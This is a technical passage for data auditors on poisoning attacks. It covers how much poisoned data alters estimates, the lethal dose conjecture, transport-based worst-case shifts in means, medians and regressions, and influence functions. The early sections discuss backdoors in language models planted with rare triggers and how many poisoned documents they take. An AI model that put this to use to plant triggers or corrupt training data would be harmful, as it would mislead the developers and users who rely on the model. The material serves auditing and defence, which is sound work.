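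Let k be the number of poisoned samples that bear on some kind of input, and m the number of clean ones. The poisoned share of the relevant data is

k / (k + m),

however large the rest of the collection is. Suppose a million documents include 20 about a rare disease, and an attacker adds 30 more. The additions are 0.003% of the collection but 60% of what it contains about the disease. If the collection grows tenfold, and the clean documents about the disease with it, the same 30 documents are only 13% of the relevant data, and the attacker needs 300 to get back to 60%. If the input is a trigger that never occurs in clean text, m stays at zero and growth dilutes nothing.

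So the effect of a backdoor with an unusual trigger should depend on the number of poisoned samples, while the effect on ordinary inputs should depend on their share of the data. The results of Souly and colleagues fit the first prediction. The second fits the results of Draganov and colleagues, and also those of Halder and colleagues, whose measure of damage depends on all the data.

An adversary can take over a group of inputs by relabelling the records already there or by moving in records from elsewhere. To outvote 20 correct labels, the adversary must relabel 11 of the records, leaving 9 correct, or move in 21 records with the wrong label. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) proves a version of the relabelling result. If a region holds a share μ of the data, a budget just over μ/2 can be enough to flip most of its labels. A learner that chooses the rule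 with the fewest errors on the training file then has an error of at least μ on clean data. With μ = 0.1%, the adversary alters about 0.05% of the file. The damage would barely change overall accuracy, although every prediction in the region may be wrong.

An attack on a single image can require a far smaller share. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), 3 poisoned examples among 3 million captioned images made 40% of trained models misclassify a chosen image as intended. The same share of a larger dataset, 15 among 15 million, succeeded in 20% of models. The researchers trained 32 models per setting, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

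Relevant share cannot be the whole explanation. If a trigger occurs nowhere else, a single poisoned document makes up 100% of the relevant data, yet 100 documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The learner also needs enough examples to pick up the behaviour. Clarke and colleagues' results are harder to explain, because the clean examples they added didn't contain the trigger and so should have been irrelevant. Hu and colleagues had much less success with their rare trigger than with the natural one, although clean text should compete less with a rare string. But they tested the two triggers on different kinds of request, which may explain the gap.

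The safest approach for an auditor is to work out how many samples the adversary could alter or add, then divide by the amount of data the estimate depends on. The mean of a file depends on the whole file, while a model's answers about a rare disease may depend on a few dozen documents. If the clean data contain nothing relevant, a small share of the whole dataset is not reassuring, and the auditor has to judge the risk from the number of samples.

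### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

These experiments all tested particular training methods. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a limit for every learner. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples to predict an input correctly, then no learner can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned samples in a training set of N.

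The formal version concerns one input and its most likely label. Let n be the smallest number of clean samples from which some learner predicts that label with at least a chosen probability τ. The conjecture is that for any learner and any training set size N, an adversary who knows the clean distribution can reduce the chance of a correct prediction to that of a random guess by inserting and removing, on average, at most a constant times N/n samples. Because the constant is unspecified, the conjecture describes how tolerance scales, but an auditor can't use it to conclude that a particular file is safe with 50 bad records.

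Wang and colleagues verified the scaling in two simple problems. In the first, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so a learner can only memorise them. With 1,000 equally common inputs, it takes on the order of 1,000 samples before a given input is likely to have appeared. A file of 50,000 samples has about 50 copies of that input, which matches N/n, and relabelling those copies destroys the evidence for its correct label. In the second problem, the learner can already tell k classes apart and only has to learn each class's label. The number of samples it needs, n, grows in proportion to k, and the share of poison that defeats any learner shrinks as 1/k.

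They also studied classes whose points follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around unknown centres. An input almost equally far from two centres takes more clean samples to learn and less poison to corrupt. The proof gives a minimum number of clean samples, n, and a sufficient amount of poison, and the two are inversely proportional. It does not show that this minimum is enough to learn from.

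Their general argument considers two possible clean distributions, U and V, that are a total variation distance δ apart and require different predictions for the same input. Each sample improves a learner's ability to tell them apart by at most δ, so telling them apart with an advantage of τ takes at least τ/δ samples. The adversary can use an optimal coupling of U and V, which changes each sample with probability δ. This turns a dataset of N samples drawn from U into one that looks exactly like a dataset drawn from V, and changes δN samples on average. A smaller δ therefore raises the minimum number of samples the learner needs and reduces the share the adversary has to change.

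The argument is not a proof because learning may take many more than τ/δ samples, which makes δN larger than the conjectured N/n. This happens when labels are noisy. Suppose the label for an input is "yes" 51% of the time, and the learner must learn which answer is more common. A majority vote needs about 4,100 clean samples to be right with 90% probability. With a million such samples, N/n is about 240, but the adversary must flip about 10,000 labels to tie the vote. The gap widens as the true split approaches 50%, so no single constant can make the rule hold for every noisy problem. Using N/n as a ceiling here would greatly underestimate how much poison the learner can withstand.

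N/n is more useful as a target for defences. Wang and colleagues show that a defence that splits the data, trains a model on each part and takes a vote can tolerate on the order of N/n poisoned samples, if the underlying learner is efficient enough. This number grows with N, so the tolerable share stays near 1/n. Ordinary training may fail long before the best possible defence would, so this result is compatible with the fixed number of documents that Souly and colleagues found.

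The conjecture also has little bearing on an adversary who wants to damage every prediction at once. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the poison for one input may not work for another. In the memorisation problem, an adversary can ruin the prediction for one input by relabelling 50 records, but must relabel the whole file to ruin the predictions for all 1,000 inputs.

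### Easy and hard targets

If each input has its own lethal dose, an average success rate combines very different cases. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured this variation for attacks that aim to change the prediction for one chosen test image. They used a budget of 1% on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. For each of 100 plane images, they tried to induce each of the nine wrong labels, training eight models for each combination. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the 900 combinations succeeded in all eight models, while 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

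Models trained on clean data can help to predict which targets are hard. Xu and colleagues recorded how often such models classified each image correctly over the whole course of training. For planes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the images that models got right most consistently, and 93.83% of the time on those they got right least consistently. The budget affects how visible this difference is, as their results for pictures of dogs show:

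| Budget | Images altered | Success on consistently classified targets | Success on inconsistently classified targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 125 | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 26.3% | 66.2% |

At a budget of 1%, nearly every attack on a dog image works, so testing only at that budget would make all dog images look equally vulnerable. But on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, the predictor gave no consistent ranking, and in three of four tests the targets it rated as easy were the hardest.

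Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluators report success on the hardest targets, since an average over random ones overstates what an attack can do against a well-learned image. An auditor looking for the largest possible shift needs to test the easiest targets, because an adversary who can choose any target will pick one of those. The success rate on these targets is still only a lower bound on the danger, since a better attack may exist.

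The same unevenness appears in Hu and colleagues' results. In one of their runs with the rare trigger, about 4% of individual attempts succeeded, and 20% of requests had at least one success in 32 attempts. If every request had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, about 73% of requests would have had at least one. The successes were therefore concentrated on a fifth of the requests, where about 20% of attempts succeeded.

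## Computing the largest shift in a mean or a median

Once the auditor has fixed the cost of each change and the size of the budget, they can compute the largest shift in a mean by solving a linear programme, by hand if it is small. A median takes one more step. When values can be extreme, a limit on the number of changed records protects the median far better than the mean, but a limit on the average distance moved protects the mean better.

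### The adversary's problem as a linear programme

Many estimates are averages of some fixed function f over the records. If f(y) = y, the average is the mean. If f(y) is 1 when y is at least 7 and 0 otherwise, the average is the share of values that are at least 7.

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the clean records and y₁, y₂, … the values that the adversary could write, including the clean ones. Changing xᵢ to yⱼ costs cᵢⱼ per unit of mass, the adversary moves mass πᵢⱼ from xᵢ to yⱼ, and the budget is B. The problem is to

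maximise Σ f(yⱼ) · πᵢⱼ over all πᵢⱼ ≥ 0,
with Σⱼ πᵢⱼ = 1/n for every record i, and Σ cᵢⱼ · πᵢⱼ ≤ B.

The largest upward shift is this maximum minus the clean average. To find the largest downward shift, the auditor solves the problem again with −f in place of f.

Kuhn and colleagues call this search for the worst distribution "nature's subproblem". For an average, the function f does not change with the data, so results from distributionally robust optimisation apply directly, even though a poisoner acts before the learner rather than after it.

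The earlier sample of 2, 4, 4, 6 and 9 has a mean of 5 and a median of 4. If the software accepts only values from 0 to 10, raising one record to 10 adds 8, 6, 6, 4 or 1 to the total, depending on the record. The best single upward replacement is again 2 to 10, which raises the mean by 1.6. The adversary can lower the mean by 1.8 by changing the 9 to 0, so the larger risk in this file is an underestimate. The examples below use upward shifts because the arithmetic is simpler.

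### The price of a unit of budget

By trying out plans, the auditor can show that a shift is possible but not that a larger one is impossible. Ruling out a larger shift requires an upper bound, which the auditor can get by using a Lagrange multiplier for the budget constraint.

Choose any price λ ≥ 0. A plan within the budget leaves B − Σ cᵢⱼπᵢⱼ unspent, which is never negative, so adding λ times this amount to the objective cannot lower it:

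Σ f(yⱼ)πᵢⱼ ≤ λB + Σ πᵢⱼ · [f(yⱼ) − λcᵢⱼ].

Each record has a mass of 1/n, and the plan gains most by sending all of it to the value with the largest bracket. So no plan can produce an average above

λB + (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ [f(yⱼ) − λcᵢⱼ].

This bound holds for every λ ≥ 0. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes it smallest, and for a linear programme the smallest bound equals the adversary's maximum. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, proved that the two are also equal when the clean distribution is continuous and the adversary can choose from infinitely many values.

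Measuring B as a number of changes and the objective as the total gain multiplies both by five and leaves λ the same. With a budget of one and a half replacements, the adversary takes the whole gain of 8 from the 2 and half the gain of 6 from one of the 4s, for a total gain of 11 and a shift of 2.2. In these units, the dual bound is 1.5λ plus whatever part of each record's gain exceeds λ. The bound is 12 at λ = 8 and 14 at λ = 4. At λ = 6 it is 9 + 2 = 11, which equals the plan's total gain, so no plan can do better.

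An auditor can use the same method to check someone else's claim about the largest shift. This takes only one plan that achieves the shift and one value of λ that proves no larger shift is possible.

The best λ is also the rate at which the largest shift grows with the budget. Here an extra tenth of a replacement adds 0.6 to the total, because the adversary is partway through replacing a record that adds 6. The rate stays at 6 until both 4s are fully replaced, at three replacements, then falls to 4 and finally to 1. At exactly one replacement there is no single rate, because the last unit of budget added 8 and the next would add 6, so every λ from 6 to 8 solves the dual. An auditor can use these rates to compare safeguards, because a control that removes a small amount of budget reduces the worst shift by about λ times that amount.

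### Why at most one record is split

The plan for one and a half replacements splits a record, which no intruder can do in a real file. However, there is always an optimal plan that splits at most one record. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026) show this in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* by counting constraints. If a linear programme like this one has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive unknowns than constraints. There are n + 1 constraints here, one for each record's mass and one for the budget. Each record has at least one positive unknown, since its mass has to go somewhere. That leaves at most one extra positive unknown, so at most one record can have two destinations.

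Earlier researchers showed that n + 3 values were enough for a worst-case distribution, and then that n + 2 were enough. Gao and Kleywegt reduced this to n + 1. They also note that when the count budget equals a whole number of records, some optimal plan splits no record.

The transport answer can overstate what a real intruder could do, but only by a limited amount. If the optimal plan splits one record between two values, sending the whole record to the value that uses less of the budget keeps the plan within budget and lowers the average by at most the range of f divided by n. For the mean of 1,000 values between 0 and 10, the overstatement is therefore at most 0.01. It can be larger in a very small file. With five records and a budget of 1.5 replacements, the transport answer is 2.2, but an intruder who can only change whole records achieves 1.6.

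*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives an extreme example with a single record at 0. The adversary can raise values to at most 2 and move the data an average distance of at most 1, and f measures only the part of a value above 1. Moving the whole record to 1 leaves the average of f at 0, while moving half of it to 2 raises that average to 1/2. If values had no upper limit, there would be no best plan. The adversary could bring the average of f as close to 1 as it liked, without reaching it, by moving ever smaller shares of the record ever farther. Gao and Kleywegt show the same effect in a similar example.

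The largest shift can be infinite if f grows faster than the cost of moving, a condition that *Distributionally Robust XVA via Wasserstein Distance* (2019) expresses as a growth rate. For example, suppose the estimate is the average of the squared values, the budget limits average distance and values have no upper limit. Moving a tiny share of the mass far enough can then raise the average without bound. With five records that must each move whole and a total distance of 5, an intruder can raise the average square by at most 23, by moving the 9 to 14. The infinite answer means that no single bound holds for files of every size, even though the shift in this file is limited.

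### Spreading the budget or concentrating it

Chen and colleagues turn the adversary's problem into one of dividing a budget among records. Let bᵢ be the amount spent on record i, and let Vᵢ(bᵢ) be the most that f can average over that record's mass for that amount. The adversary then has to

maximise (1/n) · Σ Vᵢ(bᵢ), with the average of the bᵢ at most B.

For a given multiplier λ, the adversary can find the best bᵢ for each record separately, by increasing it until another unit of budget would gain less than λ. Raising λ lowers the sum of the bᵢ, so a computer can adjust λ until the sum matches the budget. Chen and colleagues designed their algorithm for convex cost functions, which include distance and squared distance but not a fixed amount per change. A count budget doesn't need the algorithm, because the adversary can take the records with the largest gains first.

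For the mean, the cost function determines whether spreading the changes helps:

- **Distance.** Each unit of distance adds 1 to the total, whichever record moves. A total distance of 5 therefore moves the mean of the five values by 1 however the adversary divides it, provided that all the moves go upwards and stay within the range.
- **Squared distance.** With a total squared distance of 5, moving all five records by 1 shifts the mean by 1. Moving one record alone by √5, or about 2.24, shifts it by only 0.45. Small moves are cheap and long ones expensive, so spreading is better.

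If records have different weights, the best plan under a squared budget moves each record a distance proportional to its weight. Suppose the first of five records has three times the weight of each of the others in a weighted mean. With a total squared distance of 5, moving the heavy record by 1.86 and the others by 0.62 shifts the estimate by 1.15. Moving every record by 1 shifts it by 1, and moving only the heavy record shifts it by 0.96.

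In *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) derive a similar rule for systems that learn how to act from a fixed set of recorded experience. They limit the total squared size of the changes and make each change proportional to a measure of the sample's influence on learning. A test that divides the same budget equally among samples can therefore underestimate the harm an attack could do.

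When the estimate depends on a threshold, the adversary does better to concentrate its changes on a few records instead. Suppose the estimate is the share of values that are at least 7, which is 1/5 in the clean file, and the adversary can move values by a total distance of 5. The 6 needs to move by 1, each 4 by 3 and the 2 by 5. Gao and Kleywegt show that the adversary should start with the records nearest the threshold. It moves the 6 and one of the 4s, leaving a distance of 1, which is enough to move a third of the other 4's weight to 7. The share rises to 2/3, or to 3/5 if records can't be split. Moving a whole record only part of the way to 7 wouldn't change the share. In *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026), the worst case likewise leaves unchanged the points that are already past the threshold and those too far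 from it to be worth moving.

A trained classifier's error rate is also a share, so the same reasoning applies to test-time attacks. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* measured how much the allocation of mass matters for image classifiers. One model correctly classified 84.59% of clean images. With p = 2, an existing attack that moved each image's full mass to a single altered version cut this to 46.71%. Optimising how much mass went to each version cut it to 31.42%, although some of the further drop came from having more versions to choose from.

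In the same experiments, attacks limited by a cap on every image did much less damage than attacks with an average budget of the same size. Using the same search method for each, the researchers reduced the model's accuracy to 58.54% under the cap, 25.19% under the average budget with p = 2, and 12.89% with p = 1. A stronger search might lower any of these figures.

### From a mean to a median

The linear programme doesn't give the largest shift in a median directly, because a median is not the average of a fixed function. But a median is at least 7 whenever more than half of the values are at least 7, and the share of values that are at least 7 is an average. For each threshold, the auditor can therefore calculate the largest share of values that the adversary could place at or above it, then find the highest threshold for which that share is more than half. *Robust Lambda-quantiles and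 extremal distributions* (2024) proves that this approach gives the exact upper limit for a median or any other quantile, whatever set of distributions the adversary can choose from.

With a count budget, it doesn't matter how far the adversary moves a record past the threshold. The table gives the highest mean and the highest median the adversary can reach in the file of five, first with values capped at 10 and then at 1,000.

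| Records changed | Mean, limit 10 | Median, limit 10 | Mean, limit 1,000 | Median, limit 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 6 | 204.6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 9 | 403.8 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 603 | 1,000 |

Raising the limit from 10 to 1,000 increases the effect of one replacement on the mean from 1.6 to 199.6, while the median still rises only to 6. In general, an adversary who rewrites a share η of the records can raise the median no further than the clean value with a share 1/2 + η of the data below it. This protection ends once the adversary controls more than half of the records. The median is also not always safer than the mean, since with values limited to 10, one replacement moves the median by 2 and the mean by 1.6.

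If the adversary instead has a total distance of 5, an average of 1 per record, the mean can rise by at most 1. To raise the median to x, the adversary needs three records at x or above. The 9 is already there, so the adversary raises the 6 and one of the 4s to x. The total distance is (x − 6) + (x − 4), which reaches 5 at x = 7.5. The median therefore rises from 4 to 7.5, which is 3.5 times the largest possible shift in the mean.

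An extra unit of total distance raises the mean by only 1/5, because the mean divides the total change by five, the number of records. At this point the same unit raises the median by 1/2, because the adversary is lifting only two records. The median doesn't depend on how far away the other records are, which protects it against extreme values but also means that the adversary doesn't need to move them.

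If the adversary can split records, it can bring the median as close as it likes to 8.67, because it needs only slightly more than half of the mass above the threshold, not three whole records out of five. It raises the 6 and just over half of one 4. Raising the 6 and exactly half of the 4 to 8.67 would cost 2.67 + 2.33 = 5, but half of the mass would still be at 4 or below, and the usual definition would put the median at 4. The median therefore never reaches 8.67 within the budget. The gap between 7.5 and 8.67 arises because the file is so small that half a record is a tenth of the data.

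Liu, Vanduffel and Bernard (2026), in *Robust distortion riskmetrics over Bregman–Wasserstein balls and their intersections*, find the same pattern in quantiles of financial losses. In the worst case, everything below the quantile stays where it is and the values just above it rise to a single point. As in the example, the adversary can approach the upper limit but not reach it. Their result covers squared distance and also cost functions that are larger for moves in one direction than in the other.

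### What a small budget can do

For a large file with a smooth distribution, the effect of a small distance budget has a simple formula. Let m be the median, f(m) the density of the data there and s the distance by which the adversary raises the median. The mass between m and m + s is about f(m) · s, and the adversary has to lift all of it to m + s. These values move by s/2 on average, so the cost is about f(m) · s²/2. Setting this equal to the budget ε gives

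s ≈ √(2ε / f(m)).

An adversary with budget ε can move the mean by at most ε. For a standard normal distribution, whose density at the median is about 0.4, a budget of 0.01 lets the adversary move the mean by 0.01 and the median by 0.22. The ratio of the median's shift to the mean's grows as the budget shrinks. At ε = 0.0001, the adversary can move the median by 0.022, more than 200 times as far as the mean.

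A shift of 0.22 in the median is also large compared with sampling error. With 1,000 normal observations, the standard error of the median is about 0.04, so the adversary can move the estimate by more than five standard errors. The adversary's shift of 0.01 in the mean is about a third of the mean's standard error, which is about 0.03.

The formula for other powers p follows from an equation in *Robust Lambda-quantiles and extremal distributions*, which sets the average of the p-th powers of the moves equal to εᵖ. For small budgets it gives

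s ≈ ((p + 1) · εᵖ / f(m))^(1/(p + 1)).

As p grows, this approaches ε, because under a cap no value can move by more than ε and so neither can the median. For the standard normal distribution, a budget of 0.01 has these effects:

| What the budget of 0.01 limits | Largest shift in the mean | Largest shift in the median |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records rewritten | unlimited | 0.025 |
| Average distance (p = 1) | 0.01 | 0.22 |
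| Wasserstein distance with p = 2 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Distance moved by each record | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An auditor can't call either estimate robust without saying which budget applies. Under an average-distance budget, with no limit on the values, the adversary can always move the median at least twice as far as the mean. Raising the median by s requires lifting at most slightly more than half of the mass, by at most s, so the average distance moved is at most about s/2.

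The formula fails when few values lie near the median. Suppose 51% of the records are 0 and 49% are 10. Moving slightly more than 1% of the records from 0 to 10 shifts the median from 0 to 10, but the mean rise and the average distance moved across all records are both only about 0.1. When the auditor has the file, calculating the threshold from the actual values is safer than estimating a density.

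Limiting the share of records rewritten as well as the average distance can protect the median much better than a distance budget alone. Suppose the adversary may rewrite at most 1% of a large normal file, with an average distance of at most 0.01. Lifting the values just above the median uses the least distance and also changes the fewest records, so the stricter limit decides the result. The median can move by 0.025, compared with 0.22 under the distance budget alone. The mean can still move by 0.01, since the adversary can move 1% of the records by 1 each. Liu and colleagues prove the same rule for combinations of their distance-based budgets around one clean distribution, where the bound on a quantile is the smallest of the separate bounds.

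The shape of the altered data can also reveal the tampering. In the normal example with p = 1, the worst case leaves no values between 0 and 0.22 and piles about 9% of all values at 0.22, which a histogram would show clearly. An adversary who has to keep a single smooth peak can't leave such a gap and must alter the data more to move the median by the same amount. For squared distance, Liu and colleagues found that requiring a single peak considerably tightened the bounds on quantiles.

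## Computing the shift in a regression or other fitted model

An auditor can calculate the largest shift in a mean with a linear programme, and the largest shift in a median by way of averages. Regression lines, spam filters and neural networks are harder, because the learner has to solve an optimisation problem of its own to produce them. It scores the model's error on each record with a loss function and chooses the parameters with the smallest average loss. For a training distribution Q,

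T(Q) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(θ, z) over Q,

where θ stands for the parameters, z for a record and ℓ(θ, z) for the loss on that record. Moving mass changes the average loss in proportion to the mass moved, but the parameters that minimise it don't have to change in proportion.

Suppose a file holds the records (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), each an input followed by a label, and the learner fits a straight line through the origin by least squares. The slope is Σab / Σa² = 14/14 = 1. If the adversary changes the last input from 3 to 6 and leaves its label at 3, the slope falls to 23/41, or 0.56. If it moves only half of that record's mass to the new input, the slope falls to 0.67, so half the move has about three-quarters of the effect, rather than the half it would have in a linear programme.

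### Influence functions

For small budgets, the auditor can replace the estimate with a linear approximation, using a tool from robust statistics called the influence function. Mix a small share η of records with the value z into the clean data, which then make up the remaining share 1 − η. The influence of z is the resulting shift divided by η, in the limit as η shrinks to zero. On a mean, for example, the influence of z is z minus the mean. For a model with a smooth loss, *Estimators from Convex Geometries of the Simplex* (2026) gives the formula

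IF(z) = −H⁻¹ · g(z).

Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, meaning the rate at which that loss changes as each parameter changes, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Both are taken at the fitted parameters. If H is small, the average loss is nearly flat around its minimum, and a few records can move the parameters a long way. For the line through the origin, the formula becomes

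IF(a, b) = a · (b − slope · a) / (average of a²).

This is the input times the residual (the gap between the label and the line), divided by a constant.

The influences of the clean records average to zero, so for a small change

T(Q) − T(P) ≈ Σ π(x, y) · [IF(y) − IF(x)].

The right-hand side is linear in the transport plan, so the auditor can reuse the calculation for averages, replacing f with the influence function.

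Under a count budget, the shift depends on the size of the influence. Each rewritten record contributes the influence of its new value minus that of its old one, however far apart the two values are. The gross-error sensitivity, γ, is the largest influence any value can have. An adversary who adds a small share η of records can shift the estimate by at most about ηγ. Rewriting that share can shift it by up to about 2ηγ, because it also removes the influence of the old values. For least squares, γ is infinite unless the inputs and labels are bounded.

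Under a distance budget, the shift depends on how steeply influence changes as a record moves. A distant value may have a large influence, but reaching it uses a lot of the budget. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) derives the first-order effect of a small Wasserstein budget from the directional derivative of the influence function.

This explains why the mean and the median did well under opposite budgets. A sample's influence on the mean rises at a constant rate without limit. Its influence on the median is limited, but it jumps from its lowest to its highest value at the median, where its slope is infinite.

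### The slope of a line through three points

Now let the adversary change only the labels of the three records, by δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃. The inputs stay at 1, 2 and 3, so the denominator of the slope stays at 14 and the linear calculation is exact:

shift = (1·δ₁ + 2·δ₂ + 3·δ₃) / 14.

If the budget limits the total squared change, so that Σδ² ≤ 1, the best plan changes each label in proportion to its input. The changes are 0.267, 0.535 and 0.802, and the slope shifts by 1/√14, or 0.267. If the budget limits the total distance to 1, the best plan changes only the label with input 3, because each unit of change there shifts the slope most. The slope then shifts by 3/14, or 0.214. Dividing the distance equally among the three labels would shift it by only 0.143.

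The squared budget allows a larger shift here partly because it allows a greater total distance of movement, 1.60. Neither result depends on the original labels, so an auditor could calculate both before seeing the labels.

Random errors do much less harm than deliberate ones of the same size. *Wasserstein-Cramér-Rao Theory of Unbiased Estimation* (García Trillos, Jaffe and Sen, 2025) defines an estimator's sensitivity to independent errors in every record as the expected squared shift divided by the variance of the errors, in the limit of small errors. The paper shows that this sensitivity equals the expected sum of the squared derivatives of the estimate with respect to the records. For the slope, the sum is (1² + 2² + 3²)/14² = 1/14. Random label errors with an expected total squared size of 1 therefore produce a typical shift of 0.154, compared with the adversary's 0.267. The ratio is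 √3 because there are three records. With 1,000 records it would be about 32, so a test that adds random noise to the data would greatly understate the shift an adversary could cause.

An estimator can also be very accurate on clean data and still respond strongly to small changes. García Trillos and colleagues give the example of a uniform distribution that starts at 0 and has an unknown upper end. The learner can estimate it with the largest observation or with twice the sample mean. With 100 observations, the largest one has about a thirty-fifth of the variance of twice the mean but 25 times the sensitivity, because the estimate depends entirely on one record.

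### The adversarial influence function

Bayraktar and Lai (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation*, extend the influence function to an adversary who sees the whole dataset and may change every number in it. The average p-th power of the absolute changes, taken over all the numbers in the dataset, can be at most εᵖ. The adversarial influence function is the limit, as ε approaches zero, of the largest possible shift in the estimate divided by ε. When the model has several parameters, the shift is the sum of the absolute changes in their estimates.

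To find the best attack, Bayraktar and Lai differentiate the condition that defines the fitted model, which gives the derivative Dⱼ of the estimate with respect to each number in the file. With p = 1, the adversary spends the whole budget on the number with the largest derivative. With p greater than 1, it changes every number whose derivative isn't zero, by an amount proportional to |Dⱼ|^(1/(p − 1)). For p = 2 the changes are proportional to the derivatives, and as p grows they become more equal. For a model with one parameter, the result is

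adversarial influence = M^(1/p) · (Σ |Dⱼ|^q)^(1/q), with q = p/(p − 1).

In the slope example with p = 2, this is √3/√14 = 0.463. A total squared change of 1 over three labels corresponds to ε = 1/√3, and multiplying 0.463 by this ε gives 0.267 again. With several parameters, the adversary must also choose which to raise and which to lower, so the calculation compares every combination of signs.

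### Small changes and outliers

A defender estimating the centre of a distribution cannot reduce the adversarial influence below 1, because adding ε to every value moves any reasonable estimate of the centre by ε. With p = 2, only the ordinary mean reaches 1, because the derivative must be the same for every record. When Bayraktar and Lai estimate the spread as well, the estimator with the smallest influence is based on squared deviations, like the standard deviation.

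These are also the estimators that a single outlier can ruin. Bayraktar and Lai therefore minimise adversarial influence subject to a cap on the gross-error sensitivity. Their solution for the centre lets influence rise fastest where the data are dense, then more slowly, and holds it constant in the tails. A simpler estimator, due to Peter Huber, lets influence rise at a constant rate up to a cutoff and then holds it constant. Applying their formula for the centre to Huber's estimator and a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 gives these figures for p = 2:

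| Cutoff, in standard deviations | Adversarial influence | Gross-error sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | unlimited | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 2.10 |
| None (the mean) | 1 | unlimited |

The trade-off is mild in the middle of the table. With a cutoff of two standard deviations, the estimate is only 2% more responsive to small changes than the mean, and no outlier can have an influence above 2.10. Near either end of the table, slightly increasing protection against one kind of change greatly reduces protection against the other.

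In regression, one method can improve on least squares in both respects. Bayraktar and Lai simulated datasets of 500 records with five inputs each and let the adversary change inputs as well as labels. Three robust methods that limit the effect of large residuals all had lower adversarial influence than least squares. A likely reason is that the derivative of a least-squares slope with respect to an input includes that record's residual. Changing the inputs of a record with a large residual can therefore shift the slope substantially, and limiting the residual's effect reduces that shift.

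### Where the approximation fails

The actual shift can exceed the first-order shift. In the example of three points on the line, if the adversary can change inputs as well as labels, with a total squared change of 1 over all six numbers, the approximation predicts a shift of 0.378 in either direction. But raising every label by 18.9% and lowering every input by the same percentage uses exactly this budget and raises the slope by 0.466, so an auditor who reported 0.378 as the worst case would understate it. The opposite changes lower the slope by 0.318.

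The error can be much larger if a small change makes the learner switch to a different solution. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* analyses such a case for an adversary who adds samples. Two equally common classes follow normal distributions on a line, and the learner predicts one class above a threshold and the other below it. In this simplified model, the learner can move the threshold or swap the two sides, but can't change how steeply its score rises. If the adversary has enough budget and can place samples far enough out, the learner swaps the sides. With class centres four standard deviations apart, its error then jumps from 2.3% to 97.7%, which can't be predicted from derivatives at the clean data. Moving the classes further apart makes the swap harder to cause but more damaging.

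### Searching for the worst file

For larger budgets, the auditor has to include the learner's optimisation in the calculation. This produces the two-level problem that Mei and Zhu described:

maximise the damage done by θ over all altered files within the budget,
where θ minimises the training loss on the altered file.

If the training loss is smooth and convex, so that it has no local minima other than the global one, the auditor can replace the lower level with the condition that the gradient of the loss is zero. The resulting single optimisation problem is usually still hard, because the altered data and the parameters multiply each other. The damage can have many local maxima, so a local search, which improves an altered file until no small change helps, may stop at one of the lower ones. The search produces an actual file that causes the damage it finds, so that damage is a lower bound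 on the worst case.

*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* reports an experiment in which an attacker rewrote training labels. The learner fitted a linear regression with penalties on large coefficients to 100 training records with 50 inputs each. The attacker's total squared change was limited to 100, about 3% of the labels' sum of squares, but this allows a typical change of 1 per label, or about 17% of a label's typical size. The attacker tried to maximise the squared error on a separate set of clean records. Averaged over five data sets, that error rose from 8.48 to about 17, while the best of 2,000 random changes within the limit raised it only to 11.3. When the researchers rewrote the problem in an equivalent form with more variables, the search stopped at about 16. Because the result depends on how the problem is written, 17 can't be treated as the maximum.

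### Bounding every possible attack

One way for the auditor to find an upper bound on the training loss under any attack is to suppose that the learner must choose a model before the adversary alters the data. This can't lower the final loss, so the worst loss under this assumption is at least as high as the worst loss when the learner fits the model afterwards. The auditor can tighten the bound by searching for the model that makes it lowest.

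In *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) use this method for an adversary who adds samples to a database index. The index fits a straight line that predicts a key's position in a sorted list, so each added key also raises the position of every key after it. For the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, the line's mean squared error is 0.13. Adding the most harmful key, 12, and then the next most harmful, 10, raises the error to 0.56. The most harmful pair, 37 and 38, raises it to 0.60, so choosing the best sample at each step doesn't always find the best attack.

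To get an upper bound, Sato and colleagues make the learner fix the slope of its line in advance but let it adjust the height afterwards. They also let the adversary add duplicate keys, which can only raise the bound. In 3,000 small cases where they could compute the true maximum, the bound was at most 9.2% above it. In larger cases, the bound exceeded the error from the step-by-step attack by 3% on average and by at most 25%. The bound is also faster to compute than the attack. Few poisoning problems allow such a precise answer, which is possible here because the model is a line with a single input.

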